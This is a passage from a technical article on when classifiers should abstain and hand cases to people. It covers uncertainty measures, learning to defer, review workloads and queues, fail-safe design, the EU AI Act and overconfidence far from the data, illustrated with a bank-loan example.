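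A Gaussian process puts the prior on the function itself, usually assuming that nearby inputs have similar scores. Uncertainty is low near the training examples and returns to its starting level far from them. In a common version with a single noise-free record at distance r, the share of the original variance that remains is 1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far similarity extends. The retired applicant is 2.1 from the nearest typical borrower. If that borrower were the only record, 99% of the variance would remain with ℓ = 1, but only 16% with ℓ = 5. The method therefore still depends on a measure of distance, now as part of the prior. Gu and Easwaran warn that a carelessly chosen prior can give misleading results. They also note that computation grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times the data requires a thousand times the computation.

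A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the gold standard because the copies can settle on different solutions, whereas many methods that need less computation explore small variations on one. But the copies differ only as much as the training procedure allows. In the two-feature example, training without a penalty gave the retired applicant anything from a 50% to a 99.8% chance of repaying, depending on the starting weights. With even a light penalty on large weights, every fully trained copy ends at (3, 3) and gives her a 95% chance.

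### Splitting the uncertainty

Researchers commonly measure disagreement in bits, using entropy. For a probability p of repayment, the entropy is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. For a set of models, the total splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

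The usual reading is that the average entropy is aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information is epistemic. Mutual information is zero when all the models give the same probability, and high when each is confident in a different answer. Treating the weights (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6) as equally plausible gives:

| Applicant | Probabilities of repaying | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
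|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired applicant, (2, −1) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary borrower, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Average borrower, (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unusual but safe, (3, 0.5) | 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Mutual information separates the retired applicant from the ordinary borrower, although the single model with weights (3, 3) gives 95% confidence for both. A rejector based only on mutual information also accepts the applicant at (3, 0.5), whom a density test would reject. However, it accepts the average borrower too, for whom the classifier's answer is no better than chance, so it detects novel cases but misses ambiguous ones.

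The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less reliable than the table suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. One is the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data. The average entropy only estimates this, and the estimate can be very poor when data are scarce. Suppose 60% of people like the retired applicant repay. Unlimited data would still leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether she will repay, but the table puts the irreducible part at 0.10. The three models are each confident, so their average entropy is low regardless of how often pensioners actually repay.

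In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, even very simple models that would learn the true process given enough data gave coarse estimates, because they simulated future data badly when they had few examples. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated cleanly in large models.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If an error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.1, this gives Chow's rule, applied to the average prediction. The rule sends both the retired applicant, whose average is 65%, and the average borrower to a person. The distinction between model disagreement and inherent unpredictability matters more for what the bank does next, because records of similar borrowers could settle the retired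 applicant's case but wouldn't make the average borrower predictable.

### Answers that change when the model is retrained

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, test for disagreement by retraining the same kind of model on slightly different data. They draw records at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, until they have a new set of the same size. They train a model on it and repeat the process, usually for 101 models. Self-consistency is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree about a person:

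self-consistency = 1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B · (B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each class. The result ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. In the main experiments the system abstains below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree for it to make a prediction.

In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so a different draw of training records could easily have reversed the prediction. Averaged over the models, error rates differed little between racial groups, so a fairness test that compares those rates would not have revealed this instability.

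Abstaining also removed many errors. On Old Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, individual models had an error rate of 17%. The system's error rate was 8% on the people it classified and would have been close to 40% on those it declined to classify. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the declined cases are well worth reviewing, even though about three in five of the rejected predictions would have been right.

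Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters was itself the majority vote of many models. These voters agreed more often, so the system abstained less, but its error rate on the people it classified rose to 14%. Averaging reduces the variation between models without adding any information about the people they disagree on.

In sparse regions, resampling can miss an answer that depends on no records, though it can detect one that depends on a handful. If all the bank's records have equal savings and income, so do the records in every new set drawn from them. With a light penalty, all 101 models then have nearly equal weights, and the retired applicant gets a self-consistency of 1. If the records include three exceptions, about 5% of the new sets contain none of them and the rest contain different mixtures, so the answer for her may change from model to model.

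### When all the models share an assumption

Critics can object that the set of models is an assumption, so the models may agree only because they share a bias. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that models can be perfectly self-consistent but wrong, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found such cases among medical classifiers. The measured disagreement also depends on how wide the set is. If the bank considers only the weights (2.5, 3.5), (3, 3) and (3.5, 2.5), the mutual information for the retired applicant falls from 0.83 to 0.05 bits.

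A method from Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, shows how easy it is to make such an assumption without noticing. It considers every model whose score changes by no more than L per unit of distance, and answers only if all of them agree. A past borrower who repaid and has a score of m then rules out "default" for anyone within a distance of m/L. For a linear model, Khosravani suggests setting L to the length of the trained weight vector, which is 4.24 for (3, 3). A past borrower at (3, 3) has a score of 18, which rules out "default" within a distance of 4.24. The retired applicant is 4.12 away, so the method answers "repay". But the weights (6, 0) and (0, 6) have a length of 6, so this choice of L had already excluded them. With L = 6, no record with equal savings and income could settle her case. Khosravani states that the method certifies agreement within the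 chosen set, not correctness.

Defenders can reply that, as Mitchell and Wolpert showed, every answer outside the training data needs some assumption, and that this approach at least lets the bank state and vary that assumption. The bank can remove the penalty, or add decision trees that split on savings and others that split on income, and see whether the answer changes. Disagreement is also stronger evidence than agreement, because if two models that fit the records predict opposite outcomes for the same applicant, one of them must be wrong, whereas models that agree may all be wrong.

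Widening the set of plausible models can lead to too many rejections. Allowing every linear classifier led to the rejection of nearly everyone. The designer has to decide which models are plausible instead of choosing a distance threshold.

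## What happens to a rejected case

Whichever test triggers a rejection, someone still has to decide the case, and the applicant or patient has to wait until they do.

### What safe fail demands

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stays safe when it stops doing its job. Besides fuses, Varshney mentions safety valves on boilers and dead man's switches on trains. A dead man's switch applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing a handle or pedal, for example after collapsing. Nobody has to work out what went wrong first, because a stationary train is nearly always safe.

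*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, treats a rejection as a missing output that the surrounding system has to handle. Railway components exchange messages in regular cycles, and if a component misses several in a row, the system treats it as faulty and stops it safely. A classifier that sometimes returns nothing fits this design well. An aircraft can't stop safely in mid-air, so the rest of its equipment has to keep working without the classifier's output.

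Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, puts the choice of fallback, known as the minimum risk condition, before the design of the system. For the bank, this means deciding in advance what happens to applicants while they wait. A week's delay matters little if the retired applicant wants to repair her roof next month, but it has the same effect as a refusal if she is buying a house and the seller's deadline is Friday.

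The person who takes over also needs time, information and authority. A loan officer with four minutes per file can do little more than skim it. An officer who sees only the features the classifier saw, and has never dealt with a pensioner, may have to guess. If officers must write a justification every time they depart from the classifier's answer, they have a good reason to accept it.

### One application from start to finish

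Suppose the bank rejects any applicant whose combination of savings and income matches fewer than 30 past borrowers. The retired woman's application might then go through these steps:

1. The classifier calculates a 95% chance that she will repay, but the support check finds only three similar borrowers, so the system withholds the answer.
2. The system keeps her application open, gives her a date for a decision, and puts the file in a loan officer's queue with the reason for the rejection.
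3. The officer asks for facts that the bank's records lack, such as whether her pension is guaranteed for life and how much of her savings she plans to spend. The officer then approves the loan.
4. The system stores her features, the classifier's withheld answer, the officer's decision and the reasons for it.
5. Years later, the bank adds whether she repaid, and uses that as the label when it retrains the classifier.

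Storing the classifier's withheld answer lets the bank check later whether rejecting such cases prevented any errors. The label used for training has to be the outcome of the loan. If the bank trained on the officers' decisions instead, the classifier would learn to imitate the officers, including their mistakes.

The bank learns the outcome only for loans it makes. Suppose its officers approve 60 of 100 such applicants, and 57 of the 60 repay. The new records show a repayment rate of 95%. If only 20 of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid, the true rate for the whole group is 77%, and a classifier trained on these records will overestimate it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a similar problem on social platforms, where moderators review only the posts that an algorithm selects. Their reviews also reach the algorithm late when the queue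 is long.

The stored cases can also reveal a new kind of failure before it does any harm, which is why Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses. The remedy might be to retrain the classifier or to redesign the whole system. But he warns that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty, so a file of rejected cases will miss some of the unusual ones. The bank can look for those by having officers check a random sample of the cases the classifier answered.

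### How many cases will need a person

Varshney's policy of sending every rare combination to a person is simple and doesn't require an estimate of that person's accuracy. Its main practical problem is the workload, which the bank can estimate in advance from its own records.

The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If N₁ is the number of combinations that occur exactly once among n past cases, then

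chance that the next case has an unseen combination ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one past case at random and treat it as the new one. Its combination is missing from the remaining records only if it occurred exactly once in the full set. The chance of picking such a case is N₁/n.

If 1,800 of a bank's 100,000 past cases had a combination that appeared exactly once, about 1.8% of new cases will have a combination the bank has never seen. At 5,000 cases a day, that is 90 cases to review. If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 22.5 hours a day, which is the work of about three full-time officers.

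The bank may also want to review combinations that it has seen only once. The same reasoning puts their share at 2·N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of combinations that occurred exactly twice. If N₂ is 700, this adds 1.4% of cases:

| Cases sent to a person | Share of cases | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen combinations | 1.8% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Unseen combinations and those seen once | 3.2% | 160 | 40 |
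| Unseen combinations, after a shift that raises their share to 20% | 20% | 1,000 | 250 |

The estimate is quite accurate as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is at most about 0.617/n for any distribution. With n = 100,000 cases, the typical error is no more than 0.25 percentage points, or 12 reviews a day. The daily number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a team that can handle exactly 90 reviews a day would fall behind on roughly half the days.

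An error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share has a reliably small relative error for every distribution. This matters most to a bank that expects very few unseen cases and employs one part-time reviewer.

The result also depends on what counts as a combination. If a combination included all forty features, N₁ would be close to n, and the bank would again send nearly everyone to a person. If the bank measures rarity by distance instead, it can use the extension in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022), which counts the past cases with no other past case within a chosen distance and divides by n.

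### When unusual cases arrive together

The formula is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the bank's team can review 100 cases a day, ten more than it receives on average. One day an advertisement in a magazine for pensioners raises the share of unseen combinations to 20%, and the team receives 1,000 cases. It finishes 100 of them that day. With ten spare reviews a day, it will need about 90 working days to clear the other 900.

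Recalculating the estimate gives little warning. Even if all 1,000 combinations are new and different from one another, N₁/n rises only to 2,800/105,000, or 2.7%, because one day's cases are a small part of the records. Counting the past hour's rejections would reveal the problem much sooner.

Waymo's driverless cars had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

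A dark traffic light is usually a rare event that a remote worker can deal with in moments. The power cut caused hundreds at once, so their usual frequency did not show how many workers were needed. Waiting for help was also a poor default, because a stationary car blocks other traffic. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on remote workers without adding staff, because the cars can recognise the situation and need less help.

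### Sending a case only where the person should do better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that ordinary rejection does not account for who receives the case. In their example, a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at detecting tumours without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the classifier's doubtful answer. They proposed learning to defer, which factors in the person's expected accuracy.

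Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system, person included. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer, z the person's answer and y the correct class. Let g(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. When every mistake costs 1, the loss is the average over all cases of

(1 − g(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + g(x) · [z ≠ y]

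where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. As with Chow's rule, the best policy takes the cheaper option at each input. If p(x) is the probability of the likeliest class, the system should defer when

P(z = y | x) ≥ p(x)

The classifier should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as it is. If each review also costs c, the person's chance of being right has to exceed the classifier's, p(x), by at least c. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. A designer who uses Chow's single rejection cost d therefore implicitly assumes that the person handles pensioners' cases as well as anyone else's.

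The retired applicant has a 65% chance of repaying, averaged over the three pairs of weights that fit the bank's records. With c = 0.1, the system should defer her case only if the loan officer is right about applicants like her at least 75% of the time. If the bank uses only the weights (3, 3), the classifier's confidence is 95%, and the system shouldn't defer even to a perfect officer. So learning to defer still requires good estimates of both the classifier's accuracy and the officer's.

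Mozannar and Sontag train a single model to make both decisions by treating "defer" as an extra class. For each training example, the loss is

−log q_y − [z = y] · log q_defer

where q_y and q_defer are the model's outputs for the correct class and for deferring, and all the outputs sum to 1. The second term rewards deferral only on examples that the person got right. With enough data, each output settles at the corresponding probability divided by 1 + P(z = y | x). If the classes have probabilities of 65% and 35% and the person is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.36, 0.19 and 0.44. The largest is "defer", in agreement with the optimal rule.

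Training the two parts together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the person finds hard. One experiment used artificial data with two groups that a straight boundary couldn't both fit, and a simulated expert who was good at one of them. Training the parts together raised the system's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over training them separately. But a classifier trained to leave certain cases to a person may be particularly bad at them, and will have to answer them anyway if nobody is available.

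### Estimating the person's accuracy from a few cases

The optimal rule compares two probabilities, and in a sparse region the bank knows neither. Suppose its officers have decided ten cases like the retired applicant's and got eight right. Their true accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence, so the bank can't tell whether it is above the required 75%. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take some 250 cases with known outcomes. If one applicant in a thousand is like her, a bank with 5,000 applications a day would receive 250 such applications in 50 days. It would then have to wait years for the loans to end, and would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

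Mozannar and Sontag conclude from their error bounds that deferral generally takes more data than plain rejection. They also tested a case in which a simulated annotator, right 95.2% of the time, had labelled only part of a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a model on about 5,000 labelled images to predict the annotator's mistakes, then used its predictions to fill in the missing labels on 50,000 others. The complete system was right 96.3% of the time. A simpler method, which estimated the classifier's and the annotator's confidence separately, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than letting the annotator decide every case.

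Filling in missing labels works when the labelled images resemble the unlabelled ones. It can't help with the retired applicant, because a model of the officer's mistakes would have to extrapolate from ordinary borrowers. The model's inductive bias would determine its estimate of the officer's accuracy on the applicant's case, just as the classifier's inductive bias determines its estimate of her chance of repaying.

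Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, choose an expert for each rejected case without training a deferral model. They use conformal prediction to find the plausible labels for a case and accept the classifier's answer if there is only one. Otherwise, they send the case to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. In a test with simulated experts and images of skin lesions, the method used 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for the trained alternatives, and was more accurate with two of the three classifiers tested.

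If an expert has no past cases involving the plausible labels, the method gives that expert a score of 0, the same as an expert who always got them wrong. This is cautious, but a new expert may never get the chance to build a record. The method also groups past cases by label and ignores where they lie in the input space. With only two classes, every ambiguous case has the same two plausible labels, so an officer's score is their overall accuracy and doesn't separately measure their accuracy on pensioners.

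Bary and colleagues treat an empty set, meaning that no label is plausible, differently depending on the measure of strangeness. With one measure, they send the case to the expert with the best overall record. With two others, they take an empty set as a sign of extreme confidence and accept the classifier's answer. A designer who relies on empty sets to detect novel inputs would therefore have to check which measure the system uses.

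*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two trained deferral methods with five uncertainty thresholds on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The trained methods first removed likely errors, but one became less effective once it deferred more than about 15% of the images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of the two had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. On images with added noise, that method consistently deferred the wrong ones. Three of the thresholds worked as intended on ordinary images, but only two did on noisy ones.

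That result is stronger evidence against learning when to reject than against taking the person into account. Both trained methods used a fixed penalty for deferral, and neither had any data on how well a doctor would do. The study also covers only one dataset. None of the classifiers was accurate enough on photographs from an unfamiliar camera to make testing deferral worthwhile.

A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts its deferrals to the expert's recent results. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than a version that ignored time. However, it gets the expert's results only on the cases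 it defers, so if it stops deferring because the expert seems tired, it can't detect a recovery. A lender using it would also have to wait years for each result.

### Queues and review budgets

The cost of a review depends on how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to a team of experts with a limited queue. The optimal rule defers a question when

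expected cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes

Suppose a wrong answer adds a loss of 1, a review adds 0.1, and each minute a case waits adds 0.001. The team finishes one case every two minutes, and no more cases will arrive. When the queue is empty, waiting adds almost nothing, so the system defers a case if its answer has less than about a 90% chance of being right. When 99 cases are ahead, a new case waits about 200 minutes, which adds 0.2 to the loss, so the system defers it only if that chance is below 70%.

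If the queue is full, the system can't defer a new case and returns the model's answer instead. This keeps the service running, but it isn't fail-safe. During a sudden shift in the data, unusual cases fill the queue, and the next one gets an automatic answer. To be fail-safe, the system would have to hold that case outside the queue or fall back on a harmless default.

Saketos and colleagues also have to learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence, and they find out whether an answer was right only after an expert reviews it. If the system overestimates accuracy at some level, it will stop deferring those answers, and no further reviews will correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. For a planned total of 50,000 questions, if every reviewed answer at some level is correct, the algorithm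 uses an accuracy of only 52% after 20 reviews and 94% after 200.

This is a sensible compromise between the two routing policies, because it sends cases to a person by default until it has enough evidence to stop. But the algorithm groups cases by confidence alone. The predictions for the retired applicant and an ordinary borrower both have 95% confidence, so 200 correct answers about ordinary borrowers would end the reviews for people like her. To protect her, the bank would have to keep a separate count for rare combinations. The algorithm also assumes that experts are always right.

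*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) starts instead from a fixed number of human reviews. It uses two thresholds on the probability of the positive class. The system answers "negative" below the lower threshold and "positive" at or above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a person. The designer chooses the pair of thresholds that gives the best results without exceeding that number of reviews.

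A reviewer who never errs prevents a mistake with probability min(p, 1 − p), the chance that the automatic answer is wrong. When accuracy is the goal, it is therefore best to review the cases closest to 50%. If the bank can review only three of its ten invented loans, it could set the thresholds at 0.40 and 0.70 on the probability of repayment. It would then review loans 8, 9 and 10, the same loans that a single confidence threshold of 0.70 rejects, and again miss loan 3.

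The framework assumes that the probabilities are correct and that reviewers make no mistakes. Muric and Minton applied it to a system that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. They estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. F1 falls with both missed and false matches. But they had no correct answers for these pairs and calculated the score from the system's own probabilities. If the system assigned high confidence to wrong answers for some unusual pairs, neither the reviews nor the estimated score would reveal the errors.

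### Credit files and diatoms

Mortgage lenders have long assessed applicants manually when they have little data about them. Someone who has never borrowed has a thin credit file or none, and may have no credit score. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has lenders assess such applicants by hand. The underwriter builds a credit history from other evidence, such as 12 months of rent, telephone and utility payments.

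This arrangement is useful because the underwriter collects new information. A person who only looked again at the empty credit file would have no obvious advantage over a classifier. Mozannar and Sontag's model allows for this by giving the expert access to facts that the classifier doesn't have. The rule that triggers the manual route is also easy to apply, since a missing score is easier to spot than an odd combination of ordinary values.

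*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work in biology. Diatoms are microscopic algae whose species indicate the quality of river water, and fewer and fewer specialists can identify them. The researchers trained a neural network on images of 759 kinds of diatom, many with fewer than ten examples, and set a confidence threshold of 0.934. The network identified 66.2% of the test images automatically and left 33.8% for taxonomists.

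The F1 score, averaged over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones, rose from 90.4% on all images to 99.0% on those the network answered. The system sent every image of some species to taxonomists, and each of those species made up less than 0.3% of the training images. A plain confidence threshold was enough to catch these images, although it would miss the retired applicant.

This would have required many unnecessary reviews. The network was right about 95% of the time overall, so even if all its errors were among the rejected images, it would have identified more than four in five of those images correctly. The result also came from a simulation on a test set, in which no taxonomist reviewed the rejected images. Specialists often disagree about damaged or ambiguous specimens, and N'gadi and colleagues note that small diatoms, or those seen from the side, are difficult for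 experts too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

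These duties cover much of what safe fail requires of the person, but they don't require a classifier to have a reject option or a bank to send rare cases to an officer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a provider may choose another. The Act also requires these systems to keep logs, and their users to retain them for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a lender that wants to compare its officers' decisions with how the loans turned out.

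The original text applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The date that applies to a lender depends on whether that amendment became law before the original deadline.

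## Does distance from the boundary mean anything where data are sparse?

Varshney believes that distance from the boundary is uninformative where data are sparse. If so, predictions there should be wrong about as often at 95% confidence as at 60%. A mathematical proof and a study with paid workers support this view, but several large benchmarks seem to contradict it.

### Confidence far from the data

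Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost every direction, the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data. The proof has three steps:

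1. Wherever the same units are active, each class's score is a linear function of the input. This divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because a convex region would also contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
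3. In that last region, the score of class k is α·(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in the same region, which is almost always true of a trained network. "Almost every direction" excludes rays along which two classes stay tied for the highest score.

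The bank's logistic classifier is the simplest case, with a single region. With the weights (3, 3), doubling the retired applicant's values to (4, −2) raises the confidence that she will repay from 95% to 99.8%. With the weights (0, 6), the same change raises the confidence that she will default. The farther an applicant lies from the records in this direction, the more confident the two models become in opposite predictions.

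Designers often reduce overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, the retired applicant's score falls from 3 to 0.3 and her confidence falls to 57%. But an applicant at (20, −10) then has a score of 3 and a confidence of 95%. Rescaling only moves the overconfidence farther from the boundary, and with two classes it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. A confidence threshold can't catch these distant inputs either.

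The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that images don't meet this condition, because every pixel has a minimum and maximum brightness. They therefore multiplied images of random noise until the network had 99.9% confidence, then moved any out-of-range pixels back to the nearest allowed value. On four image datasets, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Networks can therefore be confident about meaningless images within the allowed range, although Hein and colleagues had to search for these images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 82.5% on unmodified noise, compared with 94.9% on ordinary test images.

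A bank's data are also bounded in practice, and the retired applicant is only 2.1 from a typical borrower. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify a distance at which confidence becomes misleading.

### Networks that become less confident

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Their score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ a_kl · e^(−γ·‖x − x_l‖²), summed over the training examples x_l

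so each example's influence fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero and every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K probabilities is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + K·ε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, any applicant more than 2.0 from the nearest record has between a 40% and a 60% chance of repaying, according to the model. That includes the retired applicant. With γ = 0.1, the required distance is 6.3, and the guarantee no longer covers her. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how unfamiliar she appears.

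Hein and colleagues consider low confidence far from the data a minimum requirement for any classifier, but this requirement would sometimes make the bank too cautious. An applicant at (10, 10) is far richer than anyone in the records, and a radial basis network would give about a 50% chance of repayment. If more savings and more income never make a borrower less likely to repay, high confidence that this applicant will repay is justified.

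Training can also reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch and trained the network to assign all classes equal probability on them. They also searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. This barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiment with rescaled noise, the share of overconfident predictions fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for a dataset of house numbers. The training had no effect on unfamiliar images that looked like ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence stayed at 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

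Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. If G_j(x) are the features in the network's last hidden layer, the score of the extra class is

Σ w_j · G_j(x)² + b, with every w_j positive

The extra class's score grows with the squares of the features, while the ordinary scores grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra class's score eventually becomes the largest. For ReLU networks, the researchers prove that this happens along almost every ray, under a condition like that of the original theorem.

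Suppose that along the retired applicant's ray, the "repay" score is 3α and the extra class's score is 0.1α². The extra class scores higher only when α is above 30, and the applicant is at α = 1, so the classifier still predicts "repay". For inputs closer to the data, the method relies on training the extra class with examples of unfamiliar inputs, which the bank would have to find or invent.

Some networks avoid the original problem without a repair. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a network for each input, keeps the scores bounded. Confidence then has a maximum below 100%, but that maximum may be very high. If the scores of two classes can differ by up to 10, confidence can reach 99.995%.

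### Paying people to find confident errors

Confident errors also occur on real inputs. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied two classifiers that help advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

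The researchers instead paid online workers to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for an error, with larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample, with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. Such a sample contains more errors than a random one because it includes more low-confidence pages.

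| Classifier | Errors among workers' submissions | Errors in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

Most errors in the stratified sample were close to the decision boundary, but in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call these confident errors "unknown unknowns" because nothing in the classifier's output indicates a mistake.

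The errors the workers found also formed coherent groups. The researchers trained a new model to distinguish the missed offensive pages from the harmless pages wrongly flagged, and it did well on finds left out of its training, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. A model trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the sampled pages, and vice versa, so the two methods found different kinds of error.

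The 27% doesn't show how common such errors are. Workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they could leave out pages it got right. The researchers also didn't measure how many training pages resembled each error, so some errors may have come from regions with plenty of data.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested a case where the gap in the data was known. They trained classifiers on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. Colour alone separates the two groups, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart without using the animal's shape, and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. White coats and dog shapes are both common in the training pictures, but never occur together. This is the same problem as the retired applicant's, with colour and shape in place of savings and income.

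Their method searches for such errors among answers with at least 65% confidence. It groups cases with similar features and confidence. A person then gives the true label of a few cases from each group, and the method samples more heavily from groups where it has found errors. On the animal pictures, it soon sampled mostly white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few white cats, which were in the training data.

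The researchers compared this with checking the pictures farthest from the training data. That was less effective, probably because many distant pictures are unusual in ways that don't affect the answer. Low data support therefore isn't enough to find confident errors efficiently. The grouping method, however, works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can distinguish the clusters.

### Benchmarks that favour softmax

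If confidence were useless on unfamiliar inputs, other scores should easily beat it in tests that include them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the highest softmax value with methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against one another. They used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, and several kinds of change between training and testing:

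- corruptions, such as noise or blur, at five levels of severity
- new subclasses, such as a breed of ape missing from training, for which "ape" is still the right answer
- new classes, for which every available answer is wrong

The measure was selective risk averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows some results for a vision transformer, a type of image network, comparing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the training data.

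| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, subclass shift | 7.1% | 17.0% |
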